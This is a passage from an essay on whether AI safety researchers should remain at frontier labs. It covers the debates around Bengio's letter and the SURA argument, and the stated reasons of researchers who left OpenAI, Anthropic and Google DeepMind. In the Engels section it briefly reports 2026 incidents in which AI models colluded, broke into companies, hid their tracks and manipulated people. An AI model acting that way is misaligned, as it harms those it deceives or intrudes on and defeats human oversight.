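This seems about as much as an employee can do. By saying publicly what they disagree with, employees can partly undo the reassurance their name gives people about a lab, though they can't take back their contribution to a training run. But more people will notice that a respected philosopher works at Anthropic than will read his long post about it, so his working there will still provide some reassurance.

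### What lab staff owe the public

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* argued that worried people at the labs should publicly oppose how companies were developing AI and support a ban on artificial general intelligence. Several current employees replied, and although they held similar jobs, they differed in how they understood their position.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, repeated his often-stated view that racing to build superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe "seems really bad", and wished that people could coordinate to avoid it. Another commenter opposed any pause but supported Gao's right to speak his mind. An OpenAI employee who works on capabilities thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny, and felt good about speeding up progress because the technology helps people. That employee, too, would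 have supported a ban on dangerous superintelligence in advance.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to do what the post asked. He didn't think a ban was politically achievable, or that alignment was so difficult that every other plan would fail. He expected that calling for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues whose cooperation he needed. He thinks a person who is very worried about extinction should join a lab only if they think it will, on balance, reduce the risk. He believes his own work at DeepMind passes this test.

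A critic who had written a book in favour of a global ban replied that Nanda's silence might do more damage than he realised. Politicians look to the labs for signs of danger, and when they hear cheerful interviews about alignment research, they may conclude that the scientists have things under control. The critic asked only that researchers mention in passing that they think the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. If a lab responded by barring a researcher from interviews, the critic thought working there was probably much worse than the researcher's next best option.

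Nanda thought a large company might well do that, and that it would be ordinary corporate caution, not evidence of anything sinister. He thought an employee would risk dismissal only if they kept giving interviews after the company had told them to stop. He agreed that there was a real downside, because someone who watched his 80,000 Hours interview might wrongly assume he was speaking his mind fully. He advised people never to assume this about anyone who represents a large company in public.

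The advice is sensible, but it weakens some of the best-known reasons for staying, including Nanda's, because he and others gave them in interviews of this kind. Readers who follow it will rely more on what he said about technical matters than on what he left unsaid about his employer.

Nanda also said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees asked the world to shut down every lab, including their own. Well over 50 signed the staff letter of July 2026, but it asked for much less. The letter shows that far more people will speak up than the discussion of 2025 might suggest, but not that Nanda was wrong about support for a ban.

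### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, published an open letter asking lab employees to leave. He addressed *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work.

He began by saying that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. Because of ChatGPT, he could no longer believe this, and he began working to reduce the risks.

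Bengio said he wasn't judging those who stay and granted that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. But by the end of the letter, he told anyone who truly puts safety first that it was time to go.

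Bengio's complaint about safety work is nearly the reverse of Ellen's, which is that it helps companies launch models. He thinks it sometimes gets in the way of a launch, and that it isn't slowing the race enough because launching is the companies' main goal. They could both be right, but only about different projects, since a company will welcome a fix that customers want and resist a test that takes three months. A researcher deciding whether to leave should know whose view better describes their own project.

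Bengio rejected the race argument, whether the feared rival is China or another American company, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build this technology safely. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe, and he answered that each of them has a choice.

The letter is most persuasive about what people could do instead. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. He wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. If LawZero can use a researcher's skills well, that person gives up less by leaving than they would have a few years ago. Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave, and he doesn't discuss what would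 happen to the work they left behind. LawZero's methods would also have little effect on OpenAI's or Google's models unless someone at those companies wanted to adopt the methods.

### The argument over SURA

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, thought appeals of this kind had become too popular among people worried about AI. He criticized the position behind them, which he named SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to keep racing. Employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A country in the same position should restrict AI even if other countries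 don't.

Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that there is no pause in a large share of the futures in which humanity comes through safely. Plan C is whatever people do in those futures. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) roughly as follows.

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over those that don't.
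2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

This plan needs worried people inside the leading companies. If they all resign to raise the alarm and no pause follows, people who never took the danger seriously will be in charge at the critical moment. So Alexander thinks SURA gives up the fallback plan to try for a pause, and he doubts it makes a pause more likely.

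The case for mass resignation depends heavily on how likely humanity is to survive without a pause, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance, and humanity survives 90 percent of the time with a pause and 60 percent without one. The overall chance of survival is 63 percent. If a wave of resignations lowers survival without a pause to 58 percent, it must raise the chance of a pause to about 15.6 percent to keep the overall chance of survival at 63 percent. If survival without a pause is instead 20 percent and the resignations lower it to 18, they need to raise the chance of a pause only to 12.5 percent to offset the loss. People therefore have more reason to favor SURA if they think Plan C is nearly hopeless than if they think it would probably work.

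Mowshowitz agrees with what he considers Alexander's best point, that a pause may never come and much of humanity's hope lies in the fallback. He mainly disagrees about whether resignations damage the fallback. They would if every worried person left every lab, but the effect of a few more people leaving isn't obvious. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure. If he is right, the chance of survival without a pause in the calculation might rise instead of falling by two points, and there would be no trade-off.

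He also argues that while the world should both push for a pause and prepare for life without one, a particular person or group may do best by concentrating on one of these. This counts against Alexander's criticism of campaigners for SURA, and it is an equally good defence of the safety researcher who stays and leaves the campaigning to others.

Mowshowitz is blunter about the ethics. He doesn't usually reason in terms of moral rules, but he calls building something that might kill everyone "rather deontologically evil" and thinks a person needs an extremely good reason to do it. He also claims, in a section heading of his essay, that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's case supports him, but Mrinank Sharma's resignation drew far less attention, so someone deciding whether to resign can't count on getting as much attention as Coxon did.

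Buterin bases his objection to Plan C on an essay he admired, in which Alexander argued in the 2010s that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right. Logical argument is such a method, since ideally it can prove only what is true, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin puts Plan C in the same category as violence, because anyone who believes they are the good side can follow it and winning depends on speed and money. He says that in practice it amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of people who want America to win. He has only medium confidence in this argument, and he has some sympathy for the developers of open-weight models, in China and elsewhere, whom Plan C treats as the danger.

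Buterin's argument seems strong against a company that justifies racing by claiming better values. It is much weaker against an employee there who tests models for deception, because that person isn't trying to get ahead of anybody.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, reproduces part of Alexander's reply. Alexander said he fully supported bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most careful companies, though he accepts that they may fail to agree. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if it tries hard for a deal and fails. He wrote that someone who hates war needn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and that someone who wants a world without nuclear weapons needn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

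These analogies leave out the critics' main fear, which is that a careful company's own AI could escape its control and kill everyone, whatever the company intended. Ukraine's army does not risk killing everyone, Ukrainians included, just by getting stronger, and a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody decides to use it.

Pace offers other analogies that include this danger. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. But that government has the power to arrest both groups, and nobody has such power over the world's AI companies. His last analogy is closer to a lab employee's position. A safety company begins building a doomsday device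 because its people are more upstanding than a competitor's, and an employee has to choose between staying and quitting. Pace puts the conduct objection well here, but he assumes that the labs are building a doomsday device, which many who stay would dispute.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of his opponents' position. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training frontier models on its own terms, invites others to join it, and resumes training if they don't. The company keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and product work. A pause like this puts much less of Plan C at risk, because the worried people are still at the company if the pause fails.

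Irving's version also separates two demands that SURA combines, that Anthropic stop unilaterally and that its safety researchers resign. A person can want the first without the second, since a paused company would need more safety researchers than before.

The value of Plan C also depends on how far ahead the careful companies will be. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander that safety measures such as better monitoring and delays take a lot of resources, and that only a company with a lead can spare them. He argues that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

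In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 believes that Anthropic is already following something like Plan C, but expects its lead at the critical moment to be less than a month. CA23 credits the company with having one of the few complete plans anyone has proposed, and with probably having improved its competitors' safety practices. If the estimate of the lead is right, the third step in Buterin's summary would have to fit into a few weeks. That would make the fallback much less useful, and a safety researcher who stays mainly to be there for that pause should want to know how long it is likely to last.

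### Taking the job anyway

In a post published on 24 November, Halberstadt argues that whether today's alignment research does more good than harm is a useful question for an independent researcher choosing a topic, but irrelevant to someone with an offer from a frontier lab. Plenty of talented engineers want the job, he says, so the company will hire one of them instead. In the earlier calculation, he treats m as zero, because the work will speed up the company by the same amount whoever does it.

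The new employee can change the direction of the research. Halberstadt says a successor who doesn't care about extinction would work on whatever helps release the current model, while a worried person could choose research that might still be useful for superintelligence. The worried person would also have more influence than an outsider and could resign later, preferably with colleagues, which would attract more attention than never having applied. Halberstadt advises people to publish their red lines before they start, so that their friends can hold them to account.

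That is good advice, but very few researchers who have publicly explained their decisions have followed it. Carlsmith came close when he called losing his freedom to write a strong reason to leave.

A commenter called RationalElf objected that if somebody equally good will take the lab job, worried people can leave it to them and take jobs that only worried people are suited to, such as those at METR. RationalElf thought that labs in fact sometimes can't fill alignment posts with strong candidates, but also that METR's staff probably reduce extinction risk more per person than most labs' alignment teams do. Halberstadt replied that he was writing for people who would otherwise not work on AI safety at all, and that his own alternative was an ordinary software job.

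This narrows his argument a great deal. It applies to a software engineer choosing between offers from an alignment team and a bank. It applies much less to established safety researchers, who can usually get a good safety job elsewhere and are the people Bengio most wants to recruit.

Halberstadt also noticed that his reasoning seems to justify taking a job in capabilities research, where the company could replace an applicant just as easily. He felt that this would be a mistake but admitted that he couldn't fully explain why. His best explanation was that capabilities research is obviously bad while alignment research is a borderline case, so the other considerations are enough to make only alignment research acceptable. This relies on a version of the conduct principle. A commenter on Ellen's post in 2024 had used the same reasoning to conclude that taking a capabilities job was probably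 good for the world too.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of this argument sounds moral and turns out to depend on what is true. The table sorts the main disputes.

| Question | Who disagrees | Fact or ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose a serious risk of killing everyone soon? | Decker says no for at least three years; Hubinger puts it above 10 percent within a decade | Fact |
| Does safety work speed up the race by more than it is worth? | Ellen says yes; 80,000 Hours says no | Fact |
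| Do resignations damage the fallback plan? | Alexander says yes; Mowshowitz doubts it | Fact |
| Will a careful company have a useful lead? | Decker says a lead pays for safety; CA23 expects less than a month | Fact |
| May a person help build something so dangerous if others would build it anyway? | The Anthropic capabilities worker says yes, for now; Mowshowitz says only with an extremely good reason | Ethics |
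| May the side that thinks itself better race once bargaining fails? | Alexander says yes; Buterin objects | Ethics |
| Must lab staff tell the public what they think, even at a cost to their influence? | Nanda says no; his critic says yes | Both |

The last row is mixed because Nanda and his critic also disagree about whether anyone would listen. If a dozen frank researchers could change what politicians believe, Nanda might have to speak under his own rule about reducing risk.

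When two people share the same gloomy view of the facts and still act differently, that suggests they disagree about ethics. The Anthropic capabilities worker's opinion of the AI race is almost as harsh as Mowshowitz's. The OpenAI employee who felt good about accelerating progress has no obvious ethical disagreement with either of them, and might well resign if convinced that extinction was likely within ten years.

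The Anthropic worker's position combines the two, because it is a moral view that depends on a fact about other people. The worker would probably quit if enough staff at rival labs felt the same way. In September 2025 they thought this was far from true, and nobody has measured it since, though the letter of July 2026 suggests that worry is widespread. Staff could find out with a conditional pledge, in which each signer promises to leave if an agreed number of people at every leading lab also sign. Irving warns that companies struggle to act on conditional promises because evidence about what rivals are doing is usually ambiguous, but a count of signatures would be much easier to check.

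## Researchers who explained why they stayed and later left

Safety researchers who resign after several years at a frontier lab have tested the reasons for staying and can often say which ones failed. Eight who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind between February 2024 and October 2026 have spoken publicly about their decisions. Only Miles Brundage seems to have written down his reasons for staying while he still believed them. Some of the others recalled their earlier hopes after resigning, and the rest haven't said what they had hoped for. Recalled hopes are weaker evidence than recorded ones, because people who have lost faith in a company may overestimate how much they once had.

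### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, where he worked on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. When asked why, he first answered "no comment", but by that summer he was willing to explain. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Apollo had serious accidents, but NASA had built in enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home, while the Titanic didn't carry enough lifeboats. Saunders decided that OpenAI was putting new products first, and he left because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". He accepted that nobody can develop AGI without any risk, but he had wanted the company to take every reasonable precaution and stopped believing that it would.

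Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME, and quit in April 2024. He said soon afterwards that he had joined with substantial hope that the company would "rise to the occasion" and behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but he gradually lost trust in its leaders. Later that year he co-signed a letter, quoted by The Decoder, saying that the signers had joined to make OpenAI's systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AGI responsibly.

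Kokotajlo hoped OpenAI would change its behaviour, and he waited about two years for that to happen. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, has powers that Kokotajlo never had as a governance researcher, but he is betting on the same change.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he recalled that he had joined for the research he could do there. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, and his team lacked computing power. So his reason for joining failed because he didn't have the access he needed at OpenAI. His departure doesn't count against working at a frontier lab, because he had joined another one, Anthropic, by the end of the month. Fortune noted that he wasn't the first leader to move from OpenAI to Anthropic over safety.

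Leike didn't ask his colleagues to follow him when he left OpenAI either. In the posts that Fortune (2024) reported, he told the company's staff that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change it needed and that he was counting on them, which is close to an argument for staying.

Brundage's case is the best documented. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, he wrote that its nonprofit status had been part of what attracted him and that the change had worried him at first. He had come to accept it because the company had taken many steps to keep the new structure tied to its mission, and because many of his colleagues had raised the same worry, which reassured him about the people he worked with.

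Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, while it was trying to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation. He said its limits on publication, several versions of which he had helped write, had become too tight for him, though he thought some limits were fair. He also wanted to be less biased about the company, and to be seen that way, and he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He didn't say that the reason he gave in 2019 no longer held.

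Some readers found this too polite, and suspected that he had run out of things to tell the executives because they weren't listening. They may be right, but he also wrote that working at OpenAI was one of the most useful things most people could do, especially in safety and security. He thought policy research was more often better done outside. He expected to lose some information about the newest systems but didn't mind much, because he saw no large gap between what the labs had and what the public could use. Brundage's experience went against only the narrow claim that his own kind of work would do more good inside.

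Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024, after four years as a safety lead and researcher, and announced it on 27 January 2025. In his post, quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and thought no lab had a solution to alignment. He said even a lab that wants to be responsible has to hurry, because others can cut corners to catch up. This is an objection to relying on a careful company to lead, and it would apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Adler said he would miss many parts of the job but didn't say why he had stayed for four years.

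### The departures of 2026

According to 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, Joe Benton had led Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are. He left in late August. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In his post, he does not accuse anyone at Anthropic of breaking a promise.

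Benton left because outsiders can see so little of what happens inside AI companies. He thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, and he doubts that governments will restrain AI development while they can't observe it. He went to METR to show that independent checks are possible. He knew the replacement argument well, and describes safety researchers who feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He left anyway, though he doesn't say how he expects his successor to perform.

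Josh Engels also went to METR. *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, lists his work at Google DeepMind as post-training science and alignment stress testing. He left in August and announced it in mid-September. IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) reports that he enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Engels had long believed that the chance of losing control of AI was above 20 percent, so sudden alarm about the odds doesn't explain his choice. According to 刘, Engels grew more worried after incidents in 2026 in which models colluded with each other, broke into companies, hid their tracks and manipulated people. AI seemed to him to be becoming less aligned over time. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training and whether current safeguards are good enough. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The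 Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind at about the same time, warning that progress might be moving faster than alignment research.

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Of the eight, he comes closest to directly answering the case for staying. He wonders whether he should have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). But he says he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them.

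Robinson describes a job that left him no time to work out what to advise. People usually imagine a different failure of influence, in which a manager rejects the advice. He thinks OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the faults guarantees failures, which grow as the systems do, and that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company. OpenAI answered that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to, and it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can stop one bad launch and still exhaust the people who prepare the others.

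Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over the company's deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes spending months trying to stop it from inside. He wanted the company to keep its commitment against supporting autonomous weapons. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote to the chief executive and drew up a framework that, he says, nobody evaluated. Google signed the deal anyway. In a version of the piece that Transformer published, he asks when safety staff's influence would count if it couldn't win one binding provision in this case.

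The dispute was about military use, not AI escaping human control, and Turner was campaigning, which isn't how Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda say influence works at the company. Still, most of Shah and Nanda's examples were measures that required little sacrifice from Google. In this dispute, Google would have had to refuse terms that a powerful customer wanted, and by Turner's account the people inside got nothing. He adds that when someone signs a pledge and stays after their employer crosses the line it set, everyone learns to take the next pledge less seriously.

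### What failed, and for whom

| Who left, and when | Earlier reason for being there | When the reason became public | What failed, by that person's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | He hoped the company was like the Apollo programme | Only afterwards | The company put products ahead of precautions |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | He hoped it would grow more responsible as it neared AGI | Only afterwards | It didn't, and he lost trust in its leaders |
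| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | It was the best place for his research | On leaving | Leaders had other priorities, and his team lacked computing power |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | The for-profit arm had safeguards, and colleagues cared | At the time, in 2019 | His policy work would do more good outside; he did not disown his reason of 2019 |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | None given | Never | Even a responsible lab has to hurry when rivals cut corners |
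| Joe Benton, Anthropic, August 2026 | None given | Never | Companies in a race underinvest in safety, and outsiders can't see enough to check them |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, August 2026 | None given, though he liked the job | On leaving | The danger had grown too high, and nobody knew how to keep self-improving AI safe |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, announced October 2026 | None given, though he considered staying to fight | On leaving | Staff had no time to attempt large changes |

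Distrust of leaders is prominent in the accounts of people who left OpenAI in early 2024, and it is distinct from disagreement about safety rules. Another former OpenAI researcher wrote that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies were not. Only Leike's account centres on a broken promise of resources, though that complaint has the best outside support. Brundage expressed the clearest wish for more freedom, and Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise the company after he left.

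By 2026 the complaints had changed. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities and could solve that by moving to another lab, but Benton and Engels thought every lab was caught in the same race, which moving wouldn't fix. Engels refused two offers to change labs as Leike had. Robinson is a partial exception, since he wrote mainly about OpenAI's culture, but he too looked for the remedy outside the company. Better alternatives probably account for some of the change. METR had more money and more access in 2026 than any independent evaluator had in 2024, which raises A, the good a researcher could do elsewhere, even if the lab job is no worse than before.

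None of the eight says that the fear of being replaced by someone careless turned out to be unfounded. They left for other reasons, and their accounts don't show whether the fear was justified.

### The people who are still there

Evan Hubinger was Benton's manager at Anthropic. Benton vouches for Hubinger's sincerity about the risk and notes that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before there was money in it. The two had seen much of the same evidence and reached similarly bleak conclusions. Benton went to METR, while Hubinger was still leading alignment science at Anthropic when Axios quoted him in September 2026. Likewise, Engels worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, where Shah was leading that field when he gave his interview in December 2025. People who work this closely probably differ less over the facts than over what they could achieve elsewhere, or over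 how much harm it is acceptable to contribute to.

Samuel Marks was also at Anthropic that September, and Boaz Barak was defending the morale of OpenAI's safety staff after the year's incidents. Nanda, Shah and Joe Carlsmith gave their fullest explanations in 2025, so those explanations don't show that the three still hold the same jobs or opinions in late 2026.

These researchers mostly cite specific technical successes, such as Nanda's probes and the safety measures that Shah's team was putting into use at Google DeepMind. Barak declined to list any, and Hubinger said only that Anthropic was trying its best.

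These claims hardly conflict with what the leavers say. A probe can catch jailbreaks even at a company that is moving much too fast, and Adler or Benton could accept that without changing their minds. The stayers' evidence shows that people can do useful work in the job, but the leavers mostly dispute whether that work is enough, given what the rest of the company is doing.

### How a sincere reason can mislead

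Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. The person accepts welcome arguments quickly and searches hard for faults in unwelcome ones. This differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion and feels they reached it fairly.

In his October letter to lab employees, Yoshua Bengio describes how he once played down his colleagues' warnings because he believed that a catastrophe was remote and that other people would solve the problem. These beliefs were not foolish, since plenty of experts held both. But nothing in daily life could disprove them, so he could comfortably stop thinking about the problem until ChatGPT led him to give them up.

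Bengio was a university professor, so no frontier lab was paying him to be optimistic, but he was protecting the value of work he had already done. A safety researcher at a lab has that to protect too, along with a team, a reputation and friends who have made the same choice. Shaya Zarkesh noticed how this had affected his own thinking only after he left Anthropic.

Some of the reasons for staying resemble the beliefs that kept Bengio comfortable. Instead of "other people will solve it", a researcher who stays can say "my colleagues and I are solving it". That is a better reason, because the researcher is at least doing something, but both beliefs let a person carry on as before. A researcher can look for the bias by imagining the same argument from someone at a lab they distrust. If "it would be worse without me" sounds like an excuse from an employee of a careless rival, the researcher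 needs some further fact about their own job to make the argument more convincing.

### Review by the employer

Carlsmith didn't say whether Anthropic's communications staff had asked for changes to his post about joining, so readers can't tell how much the published version differs from the draft he showed them. Readers also can't tell what a writer leaves out from the start, knowing that communications staff will see the draft, and even the company has no record of those omissions.

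Brundage's experience at OpenAI suggests that the burden can grow without anyone behaving badly. The company had become so prominent, and people examined its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He still called some constraint reasonable. A public reason for staying that is written under such constraints may be honest and still leave out what is most awkward to say.

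A communications department that reviews a researcher's statement might remove criticism of the company but is unlikely to add any. Praise for an employer should therefore carry less weight than usual, and a damaging admission should carry more. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is more informative than his statement that it is doing its best, though both came in the same reply.

### The people who say nothing

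Only a handful of the few hundred safety staff at the leading labs have published a detailed reason for staying. The rest may be silent because they are content, afraid, bound by confidentiality or uninterested in writing about themselves. Tech Brew (2026), citing a New Yorker profile, mentions a current Anthropic researcher who often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop". Lab staff rarely voice such doubts in interviews. Turner says he asked many senior and respected people to act against the Pentagon deal and that nearly all declined.

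Public statements about staying could shift in the opposite direction from opinion inside a lab. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 60 think staying is right and 40 doubt it. In the first year, six of the 60 and one of the doubters give interviews, so most public statements favour staying. In the second year, ten doubters resign and eight of them publish their reasons, while nobody else speaks, so every public statement that year is against staying. But the resignations raise the share of researchers at the lab who think staying is right from 60% to about 67%.

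Pay and equity can distort the accounts of both those who stay and those who leave. They give staff a motive to stay, and they once kept some former employees quiet. One of these was Jacob Hilton, who said he signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement only to avoid losing vested equity (Fortune, 2024).

### Leavers have a choice to defend too

Someone who has left a job they loved also wants to believe the decision was right. It is easier to accept having left a reckless company than a fairly good one, and a departing researcher may remember the refused requests more vividly than the granted ones. A new job can also influence what they say. Benton and Engels both say the world needs better independent assessment of AI companies, and both went to work for an organisation that provides it. Leike criticised OpenAI and then joined its closest competitor. Robinson hired a public relations firm,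 though he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone.

Pressure can also make departing researchers too kind about the company they are leaving. Brundage told colleagues that OpenAI had offered to support his next project. Researchers who still hope the company will improve have another reason to hold back, because harsh criticism could deter the careful people it needs to recruit.

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter that readers could take as a compliment or an accusation. In the letter, which VKTR printed, he praised his colleagues' integrity and said he had achieved what he wanted there, which suggests he felt his work was finished. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, a line CNN (2026) quoted. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, so the company was also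 trying to shape how people understood his departure.

The claims in these accounts that others can check are more useful than the verdicts. Several people familiar with Leike's team later backed up his complaint about computing power. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could respond by saying how many such people it employs. Bot Mutiny reproduces a statement from the spokesperson Drew Pusateri, which lists improvements to security, training and monitoring but doesn't mention whom the company has hired.
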